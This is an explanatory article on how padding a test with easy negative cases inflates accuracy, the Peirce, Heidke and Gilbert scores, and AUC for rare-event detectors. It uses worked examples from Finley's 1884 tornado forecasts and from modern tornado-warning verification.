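# How negative-case padding inflates skill scores for rare-event detection

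## How correct negatives change a score

Rare-event detection means picking out the few cases in which something uncommon happens from the many in which it does not, such as afternoons that bring a tornado, sunspot groups about to flare, scans with a tumour in them, or conversations in which someone asks a language model for help with a weapon. People who build or buy such detectors usually sum up their quality in a skill score, a single number calculated from a test on cases with known outcomes. The score depends on both the detector and the cases in the test. Padding a test means adding cases in which the event is absent and easy to rule out. A test can hold almost any number of these cases, and adding them can raise the score even when the detector has not improved.

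Meteorologists have argued about how correct negatives inflate skill scores since Sergeant John Finley published his tornado forecasts in 1884. The same arithmetic has since caused the problem in solar physics, ecology, medicine and the testing of AI systems.

### Four counts and the scores made from them

A yes-or-no detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so four counts summarize its test results.

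| | Event happened | Event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | a (hits) | b (false alarms) |
| No alarm | c (misses) | d (correct negatives) |

The total, n, is a + b + c + d. For a rare event, d is usually larger than a + b + c.

Scores for yes-or-no detectors are formulas in these four letters. Ebert and Milne (2022) review many of these scores, along with the names used for each in different fields, in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*.

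| Quantity | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a + c) / n | prevalence |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / n | proportion correct |
| Hit rate | a / (a + c) | recall, sensitivity, probability of detection |
| False positive rate | b / (b + d) | false alarm rate |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | one minus the false alarm ratio |
| Critical success index | a / (a + b + c) | threat score |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | Dice coefficient |
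| Peirce skill score | a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) | true skill statistic, Youden's index |
| Heidke skill score | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | Cohen's kappa |
| Gilbert skill score | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r), with r = (a + b)(a + c) / n | equitable threat score |

The names of these scores are easy to confuse. The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are different quantities, and some authors use "hit rate" to mean accuracy.

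The r in the Gilbert score is the number of hits expected by chance if the same number of alarms were placed at random. The Heidke score uses the same random baseline. It measures the detector's improvement over that baseline in the share of correct answers, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement.

The four counts alone are not enough to calculate AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Many detectors give each case a number, such as a probability, and raise an alarm when the number passes a threshold. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen case without the event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

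### Nine thousand days out of season

A hypothetical detector for a seasonal hazard runs for 1,000 days in season. It catches 80 of the 100 events and misses 20. On the 900 days without an event, it gives 270 false alarms and correctly gives no alarm on the other 630. This is a mediocre detector. Its accuracy is 0.71, while never giving an alarm would score 0.90, and more than three in four of its alarms are false.

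Extending the test to the off season adds 9,000 days, all without events and so obviously safe that the detector gives no alarm on any of them. This raises the count d from 630 to 9,630 and changes nothing else in the table.

| | In season only | With 9,000 easy days | Limit as easy days multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Peirce | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 (the hit rate) |
| Heidke | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.36 (F1) |
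| Gilbert | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.22 (critical success index) |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The people who receive the alarms would notice no difference. They would still get 350 alarms, 80 of them correct, and 20 events would still occur without warning.

The last column gives the limit of each score as d grows while a, b and c stay fixed. Accuracy approaches 1 because d dominates both the numerator and the denominator. The Peirce score contains d only in its second term, b / (b + d), which approaches 0 and leaves the hit rate. Each doubling of the number of negatives, b + d, halves the remaining gap. If we divide the numerator and denominator of the Heidke score by d, they approach 2a and (a + b) + (a + c), so the score approaches 2a / (2a + b + c), which is F1. In the Gilbert score, r approaches 0 because its denominator is n, so the score approaches the critical success index.

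Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, reached the same limits by examining how each score changes as the event gets rarer. The result depends on how fast the hit rate falls. If it does not fall at all, the limits are the ones above. They included that case for completeness, noting that nobody had documented it for a weather forecasting system. Real forecasters miss a larger share of events as the events become more extreme, and their Peirce, Heidke and Gilbert scores fall towards zero. Padding produces the undocumented case because it makes events rarer in the test without making them harder to forecast. A hit rate that stays steady while the base rate falls sharply is therefore a reason to ask where the extra negatives came from.

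The Heidke and Gilbert scores discount successes expected by chance, but they still rise because padding weakens the random forecast used as their baseline. Scattering 350 alarms at random over the 1,000 days in season would produce 35 hits on average. Over 10,000 days, the same alarms would produce 3.5. The detector's 80 hits therefore go from a bit over twice the chance level to about 23 times it, entirely because the random forecast now places most of its alarms out of season, when no events are expected. (The Brier skill score, which grades probabilities, has a similar weakness when its reference is one average frequency for the whole sample.) CAWCR, the Australian weather and climate research centre behind a widely used guide to forecast verification, warns that random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology and suggests long-term averages or persistence. A random forecast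 restricted to the season would average 35 hits on either test.

Correct negatives affect the Gilbert score through r, and in the example they raise it by more than half. DTC's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, a training page from the Developmental Testbed Center in the United States, incorrectly states that they do not enter the score's equation and so do not influence it. The claim that they have no influence is nearly true once the event is already very rare in the test, because r is then close to zero and more correct negatives can barely lower it.

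### What the Peirce score does with a miss

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only one in the forecasting literature fit for rare and severe events, partly because it penalizes a miss more than a false alarm. They compare two forecasts that both have an accuracy of 98.8% and a Heidke score of 0.619. The Peirce score is 0.823 for the forecast with one miss and five false alarms, but 0.498 for the one with five misses and one false alarm. Ranking the forecast with fewer misses higher seems right for avalanches.

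But the test data determine how much more the Peirce score penalizes a miss than a false alarm. Each miss lowers the score by 1 / (a + c), where a + c is the number of events, and each false alarm lowers it by 1 / (b + d), where b + d is the number of non-events. One miss therefore lowers the score as much as nine false alarms in the in-season data and as much as 99 after padding, although the harm done by an unannounced storm and the nuisance of a false alarm have not changed. Ebert and Milne are right that a score for dangerous events should give misses more weight, but it is hard to see why the number of quiet days in the archive should set that weight.

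Padding can also lead to extra false alarms in actual use, because people use scores to choose thresholds. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, events follow on 10% of the days given a 10% chance. Baggio and Muzy (2026) note in *Forecasting rare exceedance events* that the threshold with the best Peirce score for such a forecast is the base rate. A calibrated version of the detector would therefore raise an alarm at a 10% chance if tuned on the season alone, but at a 1% chance if tuned on the padded test.

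### The mixture rule for AUC

AUC contains no threshold and no d, yet padding moves it too. Split the negatives into hard ones, which closely resemble event cases, and easy ones, which almost any detector would get right. Let w be the easy share. A negative drawn at random is easy with probability w and hard with probability 1 − w, so

AUC = (1 − w) × AUC on hard negatives + w × AUC on easy negatives.

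In the example, 9,000 of the 9,900 non-event days are off-season, so w is 0.91. Suppose the detector's AUC in season is 0.80 and it ranks every off-season day below every event. The combined AUC is then 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 1, or 0.98. The same weighting applies to the Peirce score at any fixed threshold.

The rule can also be used in reverse to estimate the AUC on the hard days from the headline AUC. With this much padding, a headline AUC of 0.98 corresponds to about 0.78 on the hard days, and 0.97 corresponds to about 0.67. A headline difference of 0.01, which most readers would ignore, is therefore a difference of about 0.11 in season.

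Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, demonstrated the effect with artificial data. He started with 1,000 positives and 1,000 difficult negatives that overlapped heavily with them, then added 100, 1,000 or 10,000 easy negatives. AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.85 to 0.96, although the difficult cases stayed just as difficult. He also removed the lowest-scoring half of the test negatives from two real data sets, one of census incomes and one of mammogram regions, and AUC dropped by between 0.04 and 0.09. A drop of 0.09 is about what the mixture rule predicts if half the negatives rank below every positive, since an overall AUC of 0.91 then means an AUC of 0.82 on the other half.

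His remedy is to report precision at the threshold where a flagged case and a real positive are equally likely to have the higher score. Negatives far below the threshold are never flagged, so adding more of them doesn't change the precision. On the mammograms, two classifiers both had an AUC of 0.92, but at this threshold 35% of the regions flagged by one were real positives, compared with 49% for the other.

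Morra and Lamberti (2019), in *Benchmarking unsupervised near-duplicate image detection*, studied how to find altered copies and repeat shots of the same scene in large photo collections, where nearly all pairs of images look nothing alike and are easy negatives. They searched for non-matching pairs that are easily mistaken for matches, a procedure called hard negative mining, and showed that they could use these pairs to approximate the AUC and rank competing methods.

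### More negatives or easier negatives

Suppose the 9,000 extra days had been as hard as the first 900. At the old false positive rate of 0.30, they add 2,700 false alarms and 6,300 correct negatives. The Peirce score stays at 0.50 and AUC stays at 0.80, because neither the hit rate nor the mix of negatives has changed. Precision falls to 80 out of 3,050, or 2.6%. The Heidke score and the critical success index both fall to 0.03.

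The base rate in this test is 1%, the same as in the test with off-season days. But apart from accuracy, the scores that easy days inflate most do not change when hard days are added, while precision, which easy days leave unchanged, falls sharply. A claim about how added negatives affect a score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind were added. Most disputes over padding arise because this is left unspecified.

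The Peirce score is commonly described as independent of the base rate. The CAWCR guide describes it this way, and Baggio and Muzy prefer the score partly for that reason. *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* (Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point by holding a model's performance on each class fixed while varying the ratio between the classes. But in the worked example in CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, the score tends towards the hit rate when events are rare, which seems to show a fairly strong dependence on the base rate.

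In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson call a score base-rate independent if it can be written using only the hit rate and the false positive rate. The number of negatives does not affect such a score as long as the negatives in the sample represent those in the population of interest. They point out that sampling only winters gives a different impression of a rainfall forecast than sampling all seasons. Adding off-season days makes the negatives unrepresentative. By their account, the padded test is then a different forecasting problem, and there is no reason to expect the score to stay the same.

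In *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, Baldwin and Kain drew an event and its forecast as two equal circles inside a square, with the centre of one on the rim of the other. When the event covered 28% of the square, the Peirce score was 0.15. They then shrank both circles together until the event covered about 3%, which is equivalent to surrounding the same forecast with more empty land. The Peirce score rose to 0.37, even though the circles still overlapped by the same proportion and the critical success index stayed at 0.24.

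Mason's 1989 analysis found the reverse, with a steady Peirce score and a critical success index that varied with event frequency. Baldwin and Kain attributed the contradiction to what each study held constant. Mason fixed the hit rate and the false positive rate, while they fixed the layout of the forecast and the event. To keep a hit rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1 while the event grows from 10% to 50% of the square, the forecast circle has to move much closer to the event relative to its size, and the critical success index rises from 0.37 to 0.63. Both results are correct, but padding a test with empty territory or quiet months resembles Baldwin and Kain's set-up, so Mason's finding of a steady Peirce score can't be relied on there.

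The 0.77 in the example correctly measures how well the detector separates event days from days of the year in general, which might be what a user wants if they don't know when the season begins. But the score is misleading if a reader takes it as the detector's skill during the season, or compares it with another detector's 0.50 from a test that excluded the off season.

### Precision and the base rate

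Write p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false positive rate. Ferro and Stephenson express the four counts in these terms: hits are H × p × n, and false alarms are F × (1 − p) × n. Precision follows at once:

precision = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)].

The effect is easier to see in the ratio of right alarms to false ones, which is (H / F) × p / (1 − p). In season this is (0.80 / 0.30) × (1 / 9), or about 30 right alarms for every 100 false. Adding 9,000 hard days lowers p / (1 − p) from 1/9 to 1/99 and leaves H / F unchanged, so the ratio falls elevenfold. Adding 9,000 easy days instead lowers p / (1 − p) just as far, but F also falls elevenfold, from 0.30 to 0.027, so the two changes cancel and the ratio stays the same.

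The formula gives the right precision only if p and F describe the same set of days. Combining the false positive rate of 0.027 from the padded test with the in-season base rate of 10% gives a precision of 77%, but the true figure is 23%. Combining the in-season false positive rate with the year-round base rate gives 2.6%, which is also wrong. These mistakes are easy to make because reports often give a false positive rate without describing the negatives used to calculate it.

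When the negatives are as hard as the ones in the test, a low base rate requires a very low false positive rate. At a base rate of 1% and a hit rate of 0.80, the false positive rate must be about 0.8% for half the alarms to be right. At one event in 10,000 cases, it must be about 0.008%. Improvements that small barely change the Peirce score. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues compare two models on 100 events and 5,000 non-events. One catches 80 events with no false alarms, the other catches 90 with 500 false alarms, and both have a Peirce score of 0.80. Their Heidke scores are 0.89 and 0.23. All of the first model's alarms are right, compared with about 15% of the second's.

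Near-duplicate search is an extreme case of this, because the cases are pairs of images and a million images make roughly 500 billion pairs. Morra and Lamberti calculate that a false positive rate of one in a billion would still produce 500 false alarms. Their best result was a hit rate of 96% at a false positive rate of 1.43 in a million, which is over a thousand times higher than one in a billion.

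## The tornado forecasts of 1884

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, he used the latest weather map to classify conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next several hours. In July he published three months of results. The share of his forecasts that came true ranged from 94.3% to 98.6%, depending on the month and the length of the forecast. Finley did not comment on these figures, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) suggests he thought they needed no comment.

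Finley printed no two-by-two table, but his counts fill one.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's overall accuracy was 96.6%, but 99% of his 2,708 correct forecasts were forecasts of no tornado, and 72% of his tornado forecasts were wrong. Forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have scored 98.2%. A letter to *Science* in August, signed "G." and quoted by Ebert and Milne, pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could get 95% this way.

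Finley maintained that forecasting conditions unfavourable for tornadoes also took careful study, and some of those forecasts surely did. But his table counts a "no tornado" forecast for a district beside a violent storm in the same cell as one for a cold, still morning, and the value of his forecasts depends heavily on how many there were of each.

### Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in September. In a friendly opening, which Stormscale's *Finley's Tornado Predictions* reprints, he credited Finley with encouraging progress. But he saw a "serious fallacy" in treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare. He first proposed leaving out the correct negatives and dividing the hits by all the cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.228. Meteorologists now call this measure the critical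 success index and use it for tornado warnings, where nobody counts the correct negatives. Gilbert was dissatisfied with it because its value depends on how common the event is. The same formula gives 0.966 for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts.

Gilbert therefore devised a second score, now called the Gilbert skill score, which brings the correct negatives back in to calculate the number of hits expected by chance. For Finley's forecasts, that number is 1.8 and the score is 0.216. Gilbert then varied the counts and reported, according to Murphy, that the score rises slowly with the total number of cases. If the hits, misses and false alarms stay fixed, the total can grow only by adding correct negatives, so Gilbert had described the effect of padding two months after Finley's paper came out.

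In November the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a different score, also in *Science*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts and a guesser makes the rest. If the guesser predicts a tornado with the same probability q whatever the weather, the false positive rate is (1 − i)q, because only the guesser gives false alarms. The hit rate is i + (1 − i)q. The difference between the two rates is i, the Peirce skill score. Finley's score is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, as if the infallible forecaster had made 52% of his forecasts and a guesser who predicted a tornado 5.5% of the time had made the rest. Correct negatives affect the score only through the false positive rate.

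The mathematician M. H. Doolittle wanted to reward both catching tornadoes and issuing alarms that come true. He corrected the hit rate and the precision for chance and multiplied the results, which gave Finley a score of 0.142. His correction to the hit rate subtracts the false positive rate, so that factor is Peirce's score. His correction to the precision subtracts the share of "no tornado" forecasts that turned out wrong, which was 23 in 2,703. Adding correct negatives shrinks both deductions. Doolittle noticed in 1888 that as the total number of cases grows without limit, his measure approaches the product of the uncorrected hit rate and precision.

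In that 1888 paper Doolittle also applied Gilbert's chance correction to Finley's accuracy and got 0.355. The result is the Heidke skill score, which Heidke published 38 years later. Doolittle did not claim that the score had merit. He thought Finley's mistake was to average the success rates of different kinds of forecast, and that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

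### With most of the correct negatives gone

Finley's tables don't show how many of the 2,680 correct negatives were easy. If 2,500 of them came from times and places where nobody with a weather map would have expected a tornado, removing them leaves 180. The table below also shows the scores with 59 correct negatives and with ten times Finley's number, keeping his reported hits, misses and false alarms unchanged.

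| Correct negatives | 59 | 180 | 2,680 (Finley) | 26,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Peirce | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Heidke | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Gilbert | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Doolittle (1885) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Critical success index | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Without the 2,500 easy cases, the Peirce and Heidke scores are about half what Finley's full table gives. Multiplying his correct negatives by ten hardly changes them. Gilbert was right that his own score rises slowly as correct negatives are added to Finley's table, but it doubles as they increase from 180 to 2,680. In the table Finley published, all three scores were already close to the highest values that adding correct negatives could produce.

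Peirce's thought experiment helps explain the rise. With 180 correct negatives, the formula treats the forecasts as if an infallible forecaster made 26% of them and a guesser who says "tornado" 39% of the time made the rest. The guesser is as likely to say "tornado" on a calm morning as under a building storm. Real forecasters, even poor ones, don't predict tornadoes on calm mornings, and the formula can account for this only by giving the infallible forecaster a larger share.

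All the chance-corrected scores are zero when ad = bc, which here requires 72 × 23 / 28, or about 59, correct negatives. There would then be 182 cases, 28% of them with a tornado. Since 28% of Finley's alarms were right, a hundred alarms issued at random would have done just as well. Nobody can therefore tell from the hits, misses and false alarms alone whether Finley had any skill. His critical success index is 0.23 regardless of the number of correct negatives, but a random forecaster would score 0.23 with 59 correct negatives and 0.01 with Finley's 2,680. Ebert and Milne object to the index because the score expected from guessing has to be recalculated for every table.

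In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) calculated a standard error of 0.069 for Finley's Peirce score, which is more than seven standard errors above zero, and concluded that Finley had some real skill. Padding can also inflate the significance of the score. With Finley's other counts unchanged, 59 correct negatives would give a score of zero, and by the same formula, 111 would make the score significant at the 5% level. The formula also treats the cases as independent, but neighbouring districts on the same afternoon are not. It seems unlikely that as few as 59 of Finley's correct negatives required any judgement, so he probably did have some skill, but his Peirce score of 0.52 is a poor guide to how much.

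Some of Finley's contemporaries wanted to restrict the test. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, written in 1885 and published in 1887, argued that the relevant chance of a tornado was the chance on some 50 special days when one was very likely, not on any of the year's 365 days. He objected to pooling districts that had one tornado a year with districts that had thirty or more. He also wanted credit for the hard negatives. If an unforeseen tornado in a district next to a forecast one counted fully against the forecaster, he thought, a correct "no tornado" in such a district should count about equally in the forecaster's favour.

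Hazen never calculated such a score. The one he did calculate gave partial credit for tornadoes that struck near a district with a forecast, and it raised Finley's success for June 1885 from 15%, by Gilbert's first ratio, to 49%. Hazen chose the weights himself as a working hypothesis, so the 49% deserves little trust. His point about special days holds up better, and H. H. Clayton made a similar one in 1891, when he listed periods of weather "settled and hence easily predicted" among the things to consider in any account of a forecaster's success.

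### The choice between Peirce and Heidke

A century later, meteorologists were still choosing between Peirce's score and the Heidke score, which Doolittle had dismissed. Doswell, Davies-Jones and Keller, in *On Summary Measures of Skill in Rare Event Forecasting Based on Contingency Tables* (1990), found that the Peirce score approaches the hit rate when events are rare and correct negatives dominate. They preferred the Heidke score because its limit still depends on the false alarms. Stephenson also called it a weakness of the Peirce score that false alarms barely affect it when there are many correct negatives.

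If Finley had issued another 100 alarms, of which 5 caught tornadoes he had missed and 95 were false, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.59, while his Heidke score would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.24. With the 2,500 easy cases removed, and assuming that none of the extra alarms fell among them, the Peirce score is 0.26 without the extra alarms and −0.02 with them. By the Peirce score, then, the extra alarms are a clear improvement with the padding and a loss of all skill without it. The original forecasts have the higher Heidke score on both versions of the test, which supports Doswell and his colleagues on the ranking of forecasts, at least in this example. But the Heidke score is still unreliable as a measure of how good the forecasts are, since padding nearly doubles its value for the original forecasts.

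Ebert and Milne reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. They do not cite the 1990 paper, but their case for the Peirce score is the fullest answer to it. They require a score for rare and severe events to correct for chance, measure forecasts against what happened rather than the reverse, and penalize misses more than false alarms. They find that Peirce's is the only score in the forecasting literature that meets all three requirements.

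The requirement to judge forecasts against the world comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. Ebert and Milne compare a forecaster to the detective. A perfect forecaster would have matched the 51 tornado cases and the 2,752 others, so a score should hold those totals fixed and let the number of alarms vary, as the Peirce score does. The Heidke score compares Finley with a perfect record but calculates that record's chance successes from the 100 alarms he actually gave. With 100 alarms and only 51 tornado cases, at least 49 alarms had to be false, so no perfect record was possible. Ebert and Milne call this incoherent,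 which seems a fair criticism of reading the Heidke score as a fraction of the best possible performance.

None of the three requirements protects against padding, though. The requirement to correct for chance becomes easier to satisfy as easy cases accumulate, and Ebert and Milne remark that when correct negatives dominate, any forecaster with at least one hit trivially beats chance. Holding the numbers of events and non-events fixed is sensible once someone has decided which non-events belong in the test, but padding changes that decision. The heavier penalty on misses still depends on the number of non-events. One miss is penalized as much as 54 false alarms in Finley's full table, but only as much as 5 without the 2,500 easy cases.

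The dispute over the Peirce and Heidke scores is about how freely a forecaster should give alarms, and the two scores are equal when there are exactly as many alarms as events. Stephenson constructed such a table from Finley's by cancelling 49% of his alarms at random, which leaves 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct negatives. Accuracy rises from 96.6% to 97.4% even though the cancellations were random, which is another reason not to rely on accuracy. The Peirce and Heidke scores are both 0.26. Removing 2,500 correct negatives lowers both to 0.13, so padding doubles the score even when the two measures agree.

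When the numbers of alarms and events differ, the choice of score has practical consequences. Ebert and Milne discuss an avalanche forecasting method that finds the past days most similar to today and gives a warning if at least k of them had avalanches. On Swiss data the Peirce score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. On Scottish data the Peirce score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. The Peirce score favours more warnings in both cases. Ebert and Milne regard this as right for a deadly event, and they may well be right about avalanches, although at least 70% of the Swiss warnings were false at every setting. But adding enough summer days to the archive would move the best setting by the Peirce score towards k = 1, where the method gives the most warnings.

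### The extremal dependence index

More recent work on rare events responded to a different complaint, that the usual scores fall towards zero as events become rarer and so make every forecasting system look useless. Stephenson and colleagues examined 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland and made the event rarer by raising the rainfall threshold. They adjusted the forecasts so that the number of alarms always equalled the number of events. The hit rate then fell roughly as a power of the base rate, with an exponent of about 0.21 for the Met Office's forecasts and 0.48 for forecasts that repeated the previous six hours. With those exponents, making events ten times as rare would reduce the hit rate to about 62% of its former value for the Met Office's forecasts and 33% for the repeated ones.

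The difference between these rates of decline is useful information, and the older scores lose it when they all approach zero. Stephenson and colleagues proposed the extreme dependency score to keep it:

2 ln[(a + c) / n] / ln(a / n) − 1.

As the threshold rose, this score settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and near 0.35 for the repeated forecasts, while random forecasts stayed at 0. But the formula leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who always gives an alarm gets a perfect 1. It also depends on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson fixed both problems by using the false positive rate F where the earlier formula has the base rate. With H for the hit rate, the extremal dependence index is

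(ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The index is 0 when H equals F, as it does for guessing. When events are rare and a forecaster issues as many alarms as there are events, F is close to the base rate. Each tenfold drop in the base rate then lowers ln F by a fixed amount and ln H by a smaller fixed amount, so the ratio of the two logarithms levels off, and so does the index. Raising the rainfall threshold therefore does not reduce the index to 0.

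To show that the new index does not depend on the base rate, Ferro and Stephenson compared two invented tables with base rates of 10% and 30%. Both had a hit rate of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The extreme dependency score fell from 0.59 to 0.34 as the base rate rose, while the new index was 0.67 for both. The comparison works because the false positive rate stays the same, so the non-events in the two tables are equally hard to classify.

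Easy negatives, by contrast, lower F and leave H unchanged, so the ratio ln H / ln F shrinks towards 0 and the extremal dependence index rises towards 1. For Finley's forecasts the index is 0.35 with 180 correct negatives, 0.72 with the 2,680 he reported and 0.82 with ten times as many. It rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of F, and Finley would need about 6.4 million non-events to reach 0.90. Unlike the other scores, however, it has no ceiling below 1. Finley's Peirce score can never exceed his hit rate of 0.549, however many non-events are added. On the extremal dependence index, a detector that misses nine events in ten would score 0.71, about the same as Finley, if its test had enough easy cases to bring the false positive rate down to one in a million.

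Ferro and Stephenson would object to calculating the index directly from Finley's table. They recommend first adjusting the forecasts so that alarms and events are equal in number, and Finley gave 100 alarms for 51 tornado cases. A proper adjustment would keep the alarms he was surest of, but his yes-or-no forecasts don't show which those were. Stephenson's coin-toss table is a crude substitute. On that table the index is 0.19 without the 2,500 easy cases and 0.54 with them. Adding another 24,120 correct negatives, the number needed to multiply Finley's own by ten, raises it to 0.67.

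## Tornado warnings, where correct negatives are not recorded

Finley forecast for fixed districts at fixed times, so anyone could count how often he said "no tornado". Today, US National Weather Service forecasters can issue a tornado warning at any minute and, since October 2007, for any area they outline on a map, but they never issue a "no warning". The records list warnings and tornadoes, which is enough to count hits, misses and false alarms. They do not list the occasions when a forecaster studied a threatening storm and correctly issued no warning, or the far more numerous occasions when there was no storm to study.

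The Weather Service can calculate the measures it uses for its own targets without counting correct negatives. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, list these formal measures as the hit rate, the false alarm ratio and the lead time. But someone who wants to know whether forecasters have become better at spotting tornadoes, or only readier to warn, also needs a false positive rate, which requires deciding how many correct negatives there were.

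### Leaving the cell empty

The simplest choice is the critical success index, which Donaldson and colleagues applied to severe weather in 1975. Gilbert had disliked that the score depends on how common the event is, and Joseph Schaefer argued in 1990 that this penalizes forecasters who work where tornadoes are uncommon. If two offices both have a hit rate of 0.656 and a false positive rate of 0.226, but tornadoes occur in 10% of one office's cases and 5% of the other's, the first scores 0.22 and the second 0.12.

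Stumpf, Karstens and Rothfusz (2015), in *Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, point out that the Weather Service calculates the official version of the index by combining a hit rate from a table of tornado reports with a false alarm ratio from a table of warnings, as if both came from one table. The two tables can have different numbers of hits. Anderson-Frey and Brooks (2021), in *Compared to What*, studied 16,232 tornadoes and 49,740 warnings from 2003 to 2017. Forecasters warned of 65.6% of the tornadoes (about 10,600) in advance, and 24.4% of the warnings (about 12,100) had a tornado in them. These counts can differ because a warning issued after a tornado has touched down can add to the second but not the first, and because one long tornado can verify several warnings.

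### Counting the silences

Schaefer wanted a score that corrected for chance, so he had to estimate the missing number of correct negatives. He assumed that forecasters decided between "tornado" and "no tornado" every ten minutes whenever a storm's radar echo extended above 40,000 feet. This at least restricts the count to storms that a forecaster would probably be watching. But storms with lower echoes also produce tornadoes, particularly in winter, and there is no meteorological reason to use ten-minute intervals rather than five-minute ones, which would double the number of decisions.

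Doswell, Davies-Jones and Keller, whose work on the limits of the Peirce and Heidke scores came out the same year, laid a grid over the map and treated each square in each hour as a separate case. This fills every cell of the two-by-two table, but the numbers depend on the grid. Halving the spacing roughly quadruples the number of false-alarm squares and quiet squares, while a brief tornado still touches only one square, so the effect resembles adding hard negatives. Extending the grid over states or months without storms is padding, because it adds only quiet squares.

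In 2004, Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) used a simpler method to estimate the correct negatives. He left out trivially easy warning situations and assumed that a tornado occurs in one in ten of the difficult ones. The number of difficult situations without a tornado is then nine times the number of recorded tornadoes, and subtracting the false alarms gives the correct negatives.

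Brooks needed correct negatives for signal detection theory, in which a forecaster warns when the evidence for a tornado passes some threshold. That evidence tends to be stronger before a tornado than before a harmless storm, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between the average evidence for each kind of storm, in standard deviations, measures how well forecasters can tell them apart. This distance is usually written d′, but is called the "separation" here to avoid confusion with the count d. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, the separation can be calculated from the hit rate and the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but doesn't change the separation. Better radar or science should increase it.

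### One season under two counting rules

The 2003–17 rates can be combined into a single table for 1,000 tornadoes by ignoring the mismatch between the two official tables. Forecasters warn of 656 tornadoes and miss 344. With a false alarm ratio of 0.756, they also issue 2,033 false alarms.

Brooks's rule gives 9,000 difficult situations without a tornado, so 6,967 of them are correct negatives. Suppose each of these was an hour-long storm, and a second analyst counts the absence of a warning every ten minutes, as Schaefer did, but still counts each warning once.

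| | One count per situation | Silences counted every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 656 | 656 |
| Misses | 344 | 344 |
| False alarms | 2,033 | 2,033 |
| Correct negatives | 6,967 | 41,802 |
| False positive rate | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Peirce | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Separation | 1.15 | 2.08 |

The storms and the warnings are the same in both columns. The second analyst has counted each quiet storm six times but has not done the same for the false alarms. He has not added any clear days. Mixing units like this is easy to overlook when no one records the cases in which no warning was issued.

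Brooks's rule avoids that mistake but has an odd property of its own. If f is the assumed share of difficult situations that produce a tornado, then

false positive rate = hit rate × [false alarm ratio / (1 − false alarm ratio)] × [f / (1 − f)].

Once f is fixed, the hit rate and the false alarm ratio determine the false positive rate. A ROC plot drawn this way therefore shows only those two official statistics combined with an assumption about f, although it looks like a new measurement of how forecasters handled storms without tornadoes.

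### Glahn's objection

Brooks concluded from his plots that warnings improved between the late 1980s and the 1990s, and that the change within the 1990s came mostly from a lower warning threshold. Forecasters had begun to warn on weaker evidence, which caught more tornadoes but slightly increased the false alarm ratio.

Bob Glahn of the Weather Service replied in 2005 that this conclusion depended on separating difficult situations from easy ones, for which Brooks gave no objective criteria. Glahn had heard it suggested that the difficult cases might be those inside a tornado watch, the notice that tornadoes are possible over a wide area, but even then someone would have to decide how often to count a "no". He saw two thresholds, one separating easy situations from difficult ones and another for deciding whether to warn in the difficult ones. Brooks had let only the second vary. If situations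 that used to be difficult had become trivially easy, or the reverse, then f had changed from year to year and the years were no longer comparable. Glahn cited Murphy's condition that forecasts being compared must share the same stratification.

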